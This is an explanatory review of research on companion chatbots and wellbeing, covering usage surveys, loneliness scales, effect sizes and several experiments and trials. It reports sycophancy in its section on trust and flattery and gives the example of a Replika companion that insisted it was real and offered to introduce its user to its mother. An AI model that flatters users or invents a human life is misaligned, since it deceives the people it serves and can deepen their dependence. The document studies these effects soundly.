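# Companion Chatbots and Wellbeing: What the Evidence Shows, and How Trust, Honesty and Training for Approval Change It

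## What are companion chatbots, and how is their effect on wellbeing measured?

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance, emotional support or company, whether or not its maker built it for that purpose. These chatbots run on large language models, which are software trained on vast amounts of text to produce fitting replies to what a person types or says. Services built for companionship have attracted hundreds of millions of users in total, and people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT.

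Researchers disagree about whether companion chatbots are good for their users. Some point to better mood, less loneliness and advice without judgment. Others expect users to become dependent on the chatbot and spend less time with other people. Both sides can cite studies, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what those studies measured, when they measured it, and what they compared the chatbot with.

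### The products

Replika, launched in 2017, is among the best-known products made for companionship. Its users choose a name and an avatar for their companion and decide whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner. They can hold voice calls with it, and the software keeps a memory of past conversations, so the relationship seems to continue from day to day. Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024 (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, *Digital Companionship*, 2026). On Character.AI, users invent characters or talk to existing ones, including fictional people, celebrities and anime figures. Robb, a researcher at the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media, describes it as the most popular companion platform among teenagers. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links between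 the platform and teenage suicides.

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini also count as companion chatbots when people use them as confidants. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and some used ChatGPT for emotional support, contrary to how each product is branded. Users were drawn to both products for much the same reasons. The replies seemed personal, emotionally appropriate and always patient, and they were available at any hour.

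Unlike companion chatbots, therapeutic chatbots deliver a structured health programme. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that therapeutic chatbots had the strongest evidence for short-term relief of symptoms. They caution against applying that result to open-ended companions.

A general-purpose chatbot can act as a companion in ordinary exchanges. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, recalls being so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA [grade average] still be fine?" If the chatbot replied that one test rarely ruins an average and asked which part worried him most, it would be giving emotional support. Many people who use chatbots this way would never say that they had an AI companion.

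### How many people use them

Some of the most detailed figures for adults come from a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, conducted before a trial and reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The sample was built to mirror the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and only 5% had used products designed for companionship. The typical user therefore talks occasionally to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and findings about devoted Replika users may not apply to them.

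American figures look lower. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and about half used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts use for emotional support or advice at 10% and for companionship at 4%. The share who get emotional support or advice falls from 20% of those under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Differences in wording probably explain some of the gap between the two countries, since Kirk and colleagues counted three uses together, including the very broad "social interaction".

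Wording affects the figures for teenagers even more. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (July 2025) found that almost three quarters of American 13- to 17-year-olds had ever used an AI companion. That autumn, Pew Research Center found that 12% of the same age group had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. Robb's definition for Common Sense Media's research includes chatting about one's day and role-playing with characters from a favourite show, which explains much of the difference.

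Answers are more consistent when surveys ask about specific acts. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In March 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or about 32% of all children that age, had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Only 5% of the AI users did so daily. When all the children were asked whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

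The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students, and NPR reported that nearly two thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when in distress. But according to the foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sample came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, so it may not represent the country. Gallup polled more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

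### Trust, honesty and flattery

Chatbots behave in different ways, and some users believe them more than others do. Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a chatbot because they believe it is competent, honest or well-meaning. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable and honest the chatbot actually is.

A chatbot is honest about itself if its replies give a true account of what it is, which is software with no childhood or job. A reply to Sharda that began "I was just as nervous before my own exams" would not be honest in this sense.

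Honesty about the user means giving people a true picture of their work, conduct and prospects, including the parts they would rather not hear. A chatbot could admit to being a machine and still tell Sharda he was certain to pass, without knowing whether he had studied.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users whether or not they deserve it. Users have trouble spotting it during a conversation because undeserved praise reads the same as deserved praise.

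Relationship-seeking behaviour is anything a model does that invites the user to bond with it, such as claiming feelings, sharing a made-up life or showing personal investment in the user. Some of this behaviour is dishonest about the model itself, though a chatbot can be warm and curious without inventing anything.

In preference training, developers adjust a model to produce more of the replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. This training draws on user approval, meaning immediate signs that a user likes a reply, such as ratings, choices between replies, or the user continuing to chat or coming back. Li and colleagues note that it can make models over-agreeable as well as polite.

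### The scales

Wellbeing means how well a person's life is going psychologically and socially. Researchers measure it almost entirely with questionnaires, and they often use the same few.

| Scale | What people rate | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 20 questions on how often they feel isolated, left out or close to others | None fixed | 20 to 80, higher is lonelier |
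| WHO-5 (World Health Organization) | Five positive statements, such as having felt cheerful or rested | Last two weeks | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Nine symptoms of depression | Last two weeks | 0 to 27, higher is worse |
| GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) | Seven symptoms of anxiety | Last two weeks | 0 to 21, higher is worse |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | 54 statements on relationships, meaning, mastery, optimism and more | Life in general | 1 to 5 on each part, higher is better |

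Shortened forms are common, such as a three-question version of the UCLA scale that covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Clinicians usually look further when someone scores 10 or higher on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. Most people in a general sample score well below 10, so a chatbot could worsen their scores by much more than it could improve them.

None of these scales is suited to measuring the effect of a fifteen-minute conversation. For that, researchers measure momentary loneliness, which is how lonely a person feels right now, often with a slider from 0 to 100. Momentary loneliness can change while longer-term loneliness stays the same. Somebody might feel less lonely after every chat for a month and still give the same answers on the UCLA scale at the end.

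Researchers need separate measures for possible harms. Emotional dependence is feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when it is unavailable. Problematic use is compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of the user's life. Displacement is spending time or attention on the chatbot that would otherwise have gone to other people. Self-disclosure, which means sharing private facts, thoughts or feelings, may help or harm depending on its results. Surveys often measure these only roughly. Common Sense Media found that 42% of children who use AI daily would find a month without it hard, but the question covered homework help as well as companionship.

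### How to read an effect of 0.1 or 0.2

Because the scales run over different ranges, researchers convert differences between groups into a standardised effect:

*d* = (average of the chatbot group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. If PHQ-9 scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 5, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is one point on the 27-point scale, and 0.1 is half a point. With an effect of 0.2, the average member of the better-off group does better than about 58% of the other group, and with 0.1, about 54%. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Antidepressants outperform placebo pills by roughly 0.3.

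Few people would notice a change of this size, but it can still matter across a large population. If 10% of people score above some threshold for severe loneliness, and scores follow a bell curve, then a shift of 0.1 standard deviations toward more loneliness raises that share to about 12%, and a shift of 0.2 raises it to about 14%. An average effect near zero may also mean either that nobody changed or that some people's gains offset other people's losses.

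Small effects can only be detected reliably in large studies. A simple two-group experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and nearly 1,600 in each group for an effect of 0.1. A finding of "no significant effect" in an experiment on 100 people therefore does not rule out a benefit or harm of 0.2.

### What each kind of study can show

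In a single-session experiment, people rate their mood or loneliness, talk to a chatbot for some minutes, and rate themselves again. If people are randomly assigned to talk to the chatbot or do something else, the difference between the groups is caused by the chatbot. Such an experiment doesn't measure how people feel over the following week, and the chatbot's novelty may account for part of the result.

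A randomised trial, a study that assigns people to conditions by chance, can also run for weeks. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They randomly assigned how relationship-seeking each person's chatbot was and whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics. Such trials are the best available way to learn what regular use causes, but ten assigned minutes a day with a research chatbot may not resemble hours spent with a companion the user chose and named. It is also hard to keep a comparison group away from chatbots in 2026, because so many people already have one on their phones.

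Surveys taken at a single point in time include far more people and heavier users, but they cannot establish cause and effect. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people with AI companions, as Gault reported, but its researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the companion came first. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new school, may cause both.

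Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Researchers can check whether people who used a chatbot more in January had grown lonelier by June than others who started out equally lonely, and whether people who were lonelier in January had taken up chatbots by June. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data on young people suggest influence in both directions. The results can still be misleading, because a bereavement or break-up between the two surveys may increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

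Chatbots keep changing, so even a careful study of a 2023 chatbot, whatever its design, may describe a product that nobody uses any more. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

### Compared with what?

A chatbot's measured effect on loneliness often depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, three groups all begin at 50 on a loneliness slider. After fifteen minutes, those who talked to a chatbot average 40, those who sat alone average 48, and those who talked to a human stranger average 35. Any one experiment might include only two of these groups. Researchers could correctly report that the chatbot relieves loneliness if they compared it with sitting alone, or that it falls short of human company if they compared it with talking to the stranger.

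Having no comparison group at all is worse, because a simple before-and-after study can't separate the app's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. People tend to download a companion app when they feel unusually bad, and these spells tend to pass, so their scores would have improved over the next month even without the app.

Comparing one chatbot with another can show the effect of a particular trait, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all. Kirk and colleagues compared warmer and colder versions of a model to isolate the effect of relationship-seeking. To measure the effect of a month of use, they needed a separate sample of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot once and came back a month later. Compared with that group, people who used the chatbot for the month showed no discernible benefit to psychological and social health. Neither comparison tested the chatbot against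 talking to a friend.

The fairest comparison is with whatever the user would otherwise have done. Someone awake at three in the morning with no one to call might have done nothing, so a chatbot helps if it leaves them better off than that. But if the user would have called their sister, a study should compare the chatbot with that call.

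## Does a conversation with one make people feel better at the time?

It usually does, though the change is modest. People who chat with a friendly chatbot for fifteen minutes tend to feel less lonely than before, and less lonely than people who spend the time alone. Much of the evidence comes from a team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. Their working paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), gives detailed figures for the experiments. The *Journal of Consumer Research* published the final article under the same title in 2026, with different study numbers. For example, the fifteen-minute experiment changed from Study 3 to Study 2.

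Replika's investors told De Freitas in 2022 that reducing loneliness was one of the app's main features, according to the magazine Stanford Social Innovation Review. In Study 1, the researchers looked for signs of this in App Store reviews. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave the app 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 from the rest. But disappointed users may have deleted the app without reviewing it, so the researchers needed experiments.

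### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or nobody

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people for Study 2 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Some spent fifteen minutes chatting with "Jessie", a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. Others talked to the same chatbot after the researchers told them Jessie was a person. The rest chatted with another participant, used YouTube, or sat alone without devices. Before and after, everyone used a 100-point scale to answer the short UCLA questions about how lonely they felt at that moment.

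| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a human | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points both for people who talked to the chatbot and for people who talked to a human. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot worked as well as human company and better than YouTube. But the human was a stranger from the same website, so the experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a friend. Another group spent fifteen minutes alone without a phone, which isn't a typical way to be alone. Their loneliness rose by almost 5 points, which accounts for that much of the 12-point difference between their change and the chatbot group's.

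The groups were also small. The margin of error on that 12-point gap, roughly calculated from the reported test results, is about 5 points either way, so the chatbot was clearly better than doing nothing. Its lead over YouTube was 3.7 points with a margin of 4.7, which is too uncertain to show that talking to Jessie was better than watching videos. The results for the chatbot and the human stranger were almost the same, but the margin was more than 6 points, so a stranger might be a good deal better or worse.

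### The missing participants

Only 227 of the 601 recruits appear in the table. The researchers excluded 305 for failing a comprehension check, most of them over a question about the order of the questionnaire. The correct answer was that participants had first predicted how they would feel and later said how they felt. But they had also rated their current loneliness at the start, so "Neither of the above is true" was an understandable answer, and 74% of those who failed chose it.

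Even if these people were merely confused, excluding half a sample after the experiment makes random assignment less reliable, because the people left in each group may no longer be alike. The remaining groups did start at different levels of loneliness, from 31.9 to 42.7. De Freitas and colleagues largely answered this objection by rerunning the analysis without excluding anyone over that question and finding that every result stayed significant and in the same direction.

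The group that talked to a chatbot posing as a human has a worse problem, because only 37% of them believed the story and the researchers dropped everyone else. The 32 believers may have been unusually trusting, or their conversations may have happened to go more smoothly. Assignment to the group was also not fully random, since it included people whom the software could not pair with a human partner within a minute. The group's 10-point fall is therefore weak evidence that believing in a human partner adds anything. Experiments that change only the label on a message test that better. The ordinary chatbot group does show that people can feel less lonely after talking to something they know is software.

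### A week of daily chats

Study 3 ran for seven days in April 2024. The final analysis included 314 people who chatted with Jessie for fifteen minutes a day and 362 controls who only reported their loneliness once a day. Jessie now ran on GPT-4, a stronger model, and could use notes about each user from earlier days.

Averaged over the week, chatbot users' loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day, then smaller and steady after that. Users were also less lonely after their sessions than the control group, though the difference was clear on four of the seven days and less certain on the other three.

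Loneliness also declined from day to day, but it did so in the control group as well, by about 1.4 points a day, so that decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily questions as a kind of care. People may also report less distress as a questionnaire becomes familiar.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), perhaps because taking part took them about 20 minutes a day instead of under two. If the people who disliked Jessie left, the remaining scores would look too good. But the results barely changed when the researchers matched the two groups on demographics or, in a separate check, put the dropouts back in.

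### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think that chatbots relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. By this they mean that people feel a listener has understood their thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. Another possible explanation is conversational skill. A chatbot that replies promptly, keeps track of the subject and knows a lot might be good company even if it doesn't seem to care.

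To separate the two, the researchers built three chatbots on GPT-4 for Study 4 and randomly assigned each of 1,381 people to one of them. One was the caring Jessie, one was a capable general assistant told to be formal and unemotional, and one could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by half a point with the limited chatbot. On 100-point scales, people rated the assistant fairly close to Jessie for conversational performance (69 against 82) but much lower for making them feel heard (25 against 71).

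The researchers estimated how much of Jessie's advantage each rating accounted for. Feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of the advantage over the assistant and nearly 8 points of the advantage over the limited chatbot, while performance accounted for 1 to 3 points. These estimates suggest that feeling heard mattered more, but people gave both ratings after the conversation, so those who already felt better may have rated the chatbot as more understanding. The instructions that made Jessie caring also changed much else about the conversation. The experiment provides stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that a competent chatbot without warmth does little for loneliness.

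In Study 5 of the published article, neither self-disclosure, which might bring relief even if nobody replies, nor distraction from being alone was enough to explain the chatbot's effect on loneliness. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar De Freitas gave in Bangkok, reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling, which involves self-disclosure, or YouTube, which distracts.

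A separate team's study, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), also compared chatting with journaling, but measured happiness instead of loneliness. In it, 334 people discussed emotional topics with a GPT-4 chatbot and 193 wrote about the same topics. Chatbot users were happier afterwards than those who journaled on nine of the twelve topics, with the biggest differences on painful ones such as depression and guilt. The team, which included researchers at Google DeepMind, attributes this to the chatbot's tone, which echoed the user's mood but was usually a little more positive. On negative topics, users' own tone drifted towards the chatbot's.

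That comparison is less well controlled than De Freitas's. Heffner and colleagues do not say they assigned people to the two groups at random, and the chatbot users were on average nearly eight years older, though the team adjusted for age. Journal writers also rated their happiness after about a minute on a topic, while chatbot users did so after about five. Someone who has just described the worst time of their life may feel better after those extra minutes even without a chatbot.

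How comforting people find a reply also seems to depend partly on whether they wanted to talk to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat. People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but got the AI found it no more empathic or enjoyable than a human partner, although they were somewhat more satisfied. An AI model rated the chatbot's replies as equally empathic whether or not the user had chosen the chatbot.

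### Expecting too little

Participants in Study 2 predicted how lonely and connected they would feel, on a scale where higher scores meant lonelier. The chatbot group predicted 43.6 and later reported 34.5. People who talked to a human predicted their feelings fairly well, but those who used YouTube were too pessimistic by almost as much as the chatbot group, so the error was not unique to chatbots.

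De Freitas and colleagues suggest two reasons why people underestimated how much a chatbot would ease their loneliness. Many had little experience of chatbots, and in a small earlier survey nobody named an AI companion as a way of coping with loneliness. People may also assume that a machine cannot understand them or offer emotional support. The researchers tested neither explanation, but the first fits a later result. A year on, when ChatGPT was more familiar, a separate group in Study 3 imagined a week of chats and predicted an average drop in loneliness of 4.4 points per session, not far short of the actual 5.9.

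Even so, people continue to be surprised by how supportive AI is, though it is now more familiar. When Shi and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, participants rated the AI's emotional support well above what they had expected (*d* = 0.91). Those who chose a human and got one received less support than they had hoped for. Their partners were also strangers, and had been told to be supportive.

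### Paid volunteers and old models

Everyone in these experiments received payment, and participants may have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for. Study 4 partly addresses these concerns, because users of the limited chatbot received the same $2.75 and answered the same loneliness questions but reported no relief. Asking about loneliness in advance might also have primed people to notice an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, reported in the working paper, in which 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after chatting. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among Jessie's users and 36.9 among the limited chatbot's users, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Study 4 and this further experiment are better evidence than Study 2 because they had far larger groups and excluded few participants.

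Payment also brings in people who would never have opened a companion app. Shi and colleagues' findings suggest that people who choose to use a chatbot may get more out of it than people assigned to one, so paid studies may understate the benefit to those who choose. But the large first-day drop in Study 3 suggests that novelty inflates the measured benefit. According to Sasin, De Freitas has also reported that the loneliest people gain most. Some of that gain may not come from the chatbot, because people who score unusually high on a momentary measure tend to score lower a few minutes later whatever they do in between.

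It isn't clear that it matters much for loneliness that GPT-3 and the GPT-4 of early 2024 are far behind the chatbots people use now. Talking to Jessie reduced loneliness by 6.8 points when it ran on GPT-3, and by 5.9 and 8.7 points when it ran on the much more capable GPT-4, though the participants and instructions differed. A bigger change may be in how companies design their products. Nobody was selling subscriptions to Jessie, and an app designed to prolong conversations could have different effects.

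### From momentary relief to lasting wellbeing

The relief in Study 3 seems to have worn off by the next day. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 on the loneliness scale before their sessions, and the researchers' statistical model estimates an average of about 36 for the control group over the same week. People who had talked to Jessie the day before came back about as lonely as people who had never talked to it. De Freitas draws the same conclusion in his later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), where he writes that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

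Feeling less lonely for an hour is worth something, even if the feeling is gone the next morning. But it is weak evidence that regular users will be less lonely in a month, and the effect may fade with repeated use. Heffner and colleagues add that people tend to return to their usual level of happiness, and that a chatbot that keeps steering the conversation towards the positive may distract them from working through a problem.

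Momentary relief could get in the way of lasting improvement. Loneliness is unpleasant partly because it pushes people to seek company, much as hunger pushes them to eat. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), uses the phrase "social junk food". Someone who feels better after talking to Jessie may not bother to call a friend. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who had discussed a personal problem with a flattering chatbot were more likely than users of a neutral one to feel that they had talked it through enough. But a person who has calmed down may also find it easier to call. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt when the chat ended, but not whom they talked to afterwards.

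## Does using one for several weeks improve wellbeing?

Judging by the randomised trials, using a companion chatbot for several weeks probably doesn't improve wellbeing much. In trials of two and three weeks, people who talked to a chatbot every day ended up about as lonely as people who wrote a one-sentence diary or played word games. In another study, regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. But the trials compared very different things, and most were too small to detect a modest benefit or harm.

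### A chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, fifteen minutes with a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as fifteen minutes with a stranger. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, an article from the University of British Columbia (UBC), describes a longer comparison led by Ruo-Ning Li, a PhD candidate in psychology there. The team recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. It randomly assigned them to spend two weeks texting another first-year student every day, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Everyone filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the start and again on day 15.

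Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and was instructed to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either Sam or a peer. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted Sam or kept a journal. On the version of the scale that runs from 20 to 80, someone who began at 40 would drop to about 36 after texting a peer and about 39 after texting Sam or keeping a journal.

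Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, which fits the short-term relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured. But according to Metko's summary of the trial in the newsletter BrainPost, positive mood and perceived isolation improved only among students with a human partner.

The team found more empathy in Sam's messages than in the students' own (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*), so a lack of kind words doesn't explain why Sam had no effect on loneliness. Students, however, expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else, whereas with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". If so, feeling heard may be enough to make fifteen minutes pleasant but not to make someone less lonely two weeks later.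 The team didn't vary how much support students gave, so this remains a guess. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group and introduce you to other people.

De Freitas objects that the comparison was uneven. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered conversations from one day to the next.

The meeting makes it hard to tell whether texts from a person work better than the same texts from a machine. Students who had seen each other's faces may have trusted each other more, and they could expect to meet again on campus. The meeting matters less to a university choosing between pairing up its new students and giving them a chatbot, because the university could easily arrange for the pairs to meet. A poor memory would have made Sam a worse friend, but in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long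 experiment the chatbot could use notes from earlier days, and the relief still didn't carry over to the next day.

Sam was also more restrained than many commercial companions. Fisher writes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that Sam's instructions stated that it was not a human peer and should not press students to reveal things about themselves. Fisher's own Replika "boyfriend" sometimes insisted that it was real and offered to introduce her to its mother. A chatbot like that might relieve loneliness better than Sam did, or it might make users more dependent.

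Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement. That can't be the whole explanation, because students with human partners in the same trial did improve. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person. With about 100 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit or harm.

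Students seem to have valued the human partners more. Fisher reports that after the two weeks, 33% kept in touch with their partner and 14% kept chatting with Sam.

### Replika against word games

A trial of a commercial companion gave a similar result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Both groups uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. Word games are a sensible comparison because they also involve a few minutes of typing on a phone each day but provide no company.

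The 155 people who finished did their daily task an average of 6.6 days a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured with 18 questions about topics such as friendships and belonging), or how much they thought the task had helped or harmed their relationships. The groups were even smaller than those at UBC, with 78 people using Replika and 77 playing the games, so this trial could also have missed a modest effect.

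The researchers found one difference, in how much people wanted social contact. After a week, Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was about the same after two weeks and had disappeared by day 21. If Replika had acted as "social junk food", its users should have wanted company less than the players did. Guingrich and Graziano describe the difference as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the scale's three statements were about wanting or needing company, support and someone to talk to "right now". People might agree with those because Replika had made them more sociable, or because they felt more in need.

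Guingrich and Graziano asked participants 22 questions about how human-like Replika seemed, such as whether it could feel love or pain, make plans, or be conscious. The more people wanted company at the start, the more human-like they later found Replika (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Loneliness at the start made no difference (0.03). People who saw Replika as more human-like also reported that it had affected their relationships more (0.52), mostly for the better.

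From this, the researchers propose that wanting company leads people to see a chatbot as human-like, so they engage with it much as they would with a person. They suggest that the habits people practise there then carry over to friends and family. In their statistical model, seeing Replika as human-like accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect on relationships.

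Two findings cast doubt on the last part of this chain. People who saw Replika as human-like believed it had helped their relationships, but they scored no better on the social health questionnaire than anyone else. Word-game players who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported more effect on their relationships (0.33). Some people probably give higher ratings to whatever researchers ask them about, since seeing a mind in a game like Wordle is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships. The first part of the chain has better support, because wanting company predicted how human-like people found Replika but not how human-like they found the games. Nobody randomly assigned participants to a more or less human-like Replika, which would test the whole chain.

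Few participants became attached to the app. Of those who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% had kept using Replika after the trial, while 62% had kept playing the word games. However, Wordle is especially habit-forming, and people assigned Replika in a paid study may be less likely to grow attached than people who download it because they want a companion.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a general chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. The first group did become more attached to the chatbot, but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more. This trial is closer to the choice people face, between using chatbots for emotional support and using them only as they already do, but it was small and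 exploratory.

### Voice, text and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, tested whether the kind of conversation matters. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group combined one of three ways of talking with one of three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. They could discuss anything they liked, or they received a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how history had shaped technology.

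None of the nine groups went without a chatbot. Over the four weeks, loneliness fell by about 0.02 from an average of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, a drop of less than 1%. The time people spent with others also fell very slightly. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The UBC students who wrote a sentence a day improved by 2% without a chatbot.

The trial can test whether voice has different effects from text, and personal topics from other topics. At the end, people who used either voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and slightly less lonely than those who typed. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could discuss anything.

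These differences are tiny. The gaps in loneliness were 0.03 or 0.04, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The largest gap in dependence, between the engaging voice and text, was 0.11 on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. With nearly a thousand people, even differences too small to notice can be statistically significant.

Random assignment also protects these comparisons less than it normally would, because the researchers adjusted for how long people chatted. People who used the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. The adjustment in effect compares people in different groups who chatted for the same length of time. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was keener than most of the text group, but six minutes was typical for the engaging-voice group. Such people may also differ in other ways, which random assignment no longer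 guards against.

The advantage of voice contradicts the common expectation that people will become more attached to a chatbot that sounds human. Differences in the conversations may help explain it. Classification software detected empathy in 47% of ChatGPT's written messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People who typed also disclosed more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking aloud. But the instructions for the two voices changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of hearing a voice.

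The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more emotional dependence and more problematic use. The advantages of voice were also smaller among heavier users. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot rather than being assigned an amount, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

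Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, so the result isn't simply due to lonelier people choosing to chat more. But a quarrel or another upset during the month could still have increased both loneliness and use. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign some people to half an hour a day and others to five minutes. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours, because average use was only 5.3 minutes a day.

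The researchers first measured dependence after people had used the chatbot for a week, so the baseline included any dependence that formed in the first few days.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away from people who were used to it, because giving someone a new chatbot for a few weeks can't show the effects of years of use. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many researchers had already studied what happens when people start using AI, and that the team wanted to understand sustained use.

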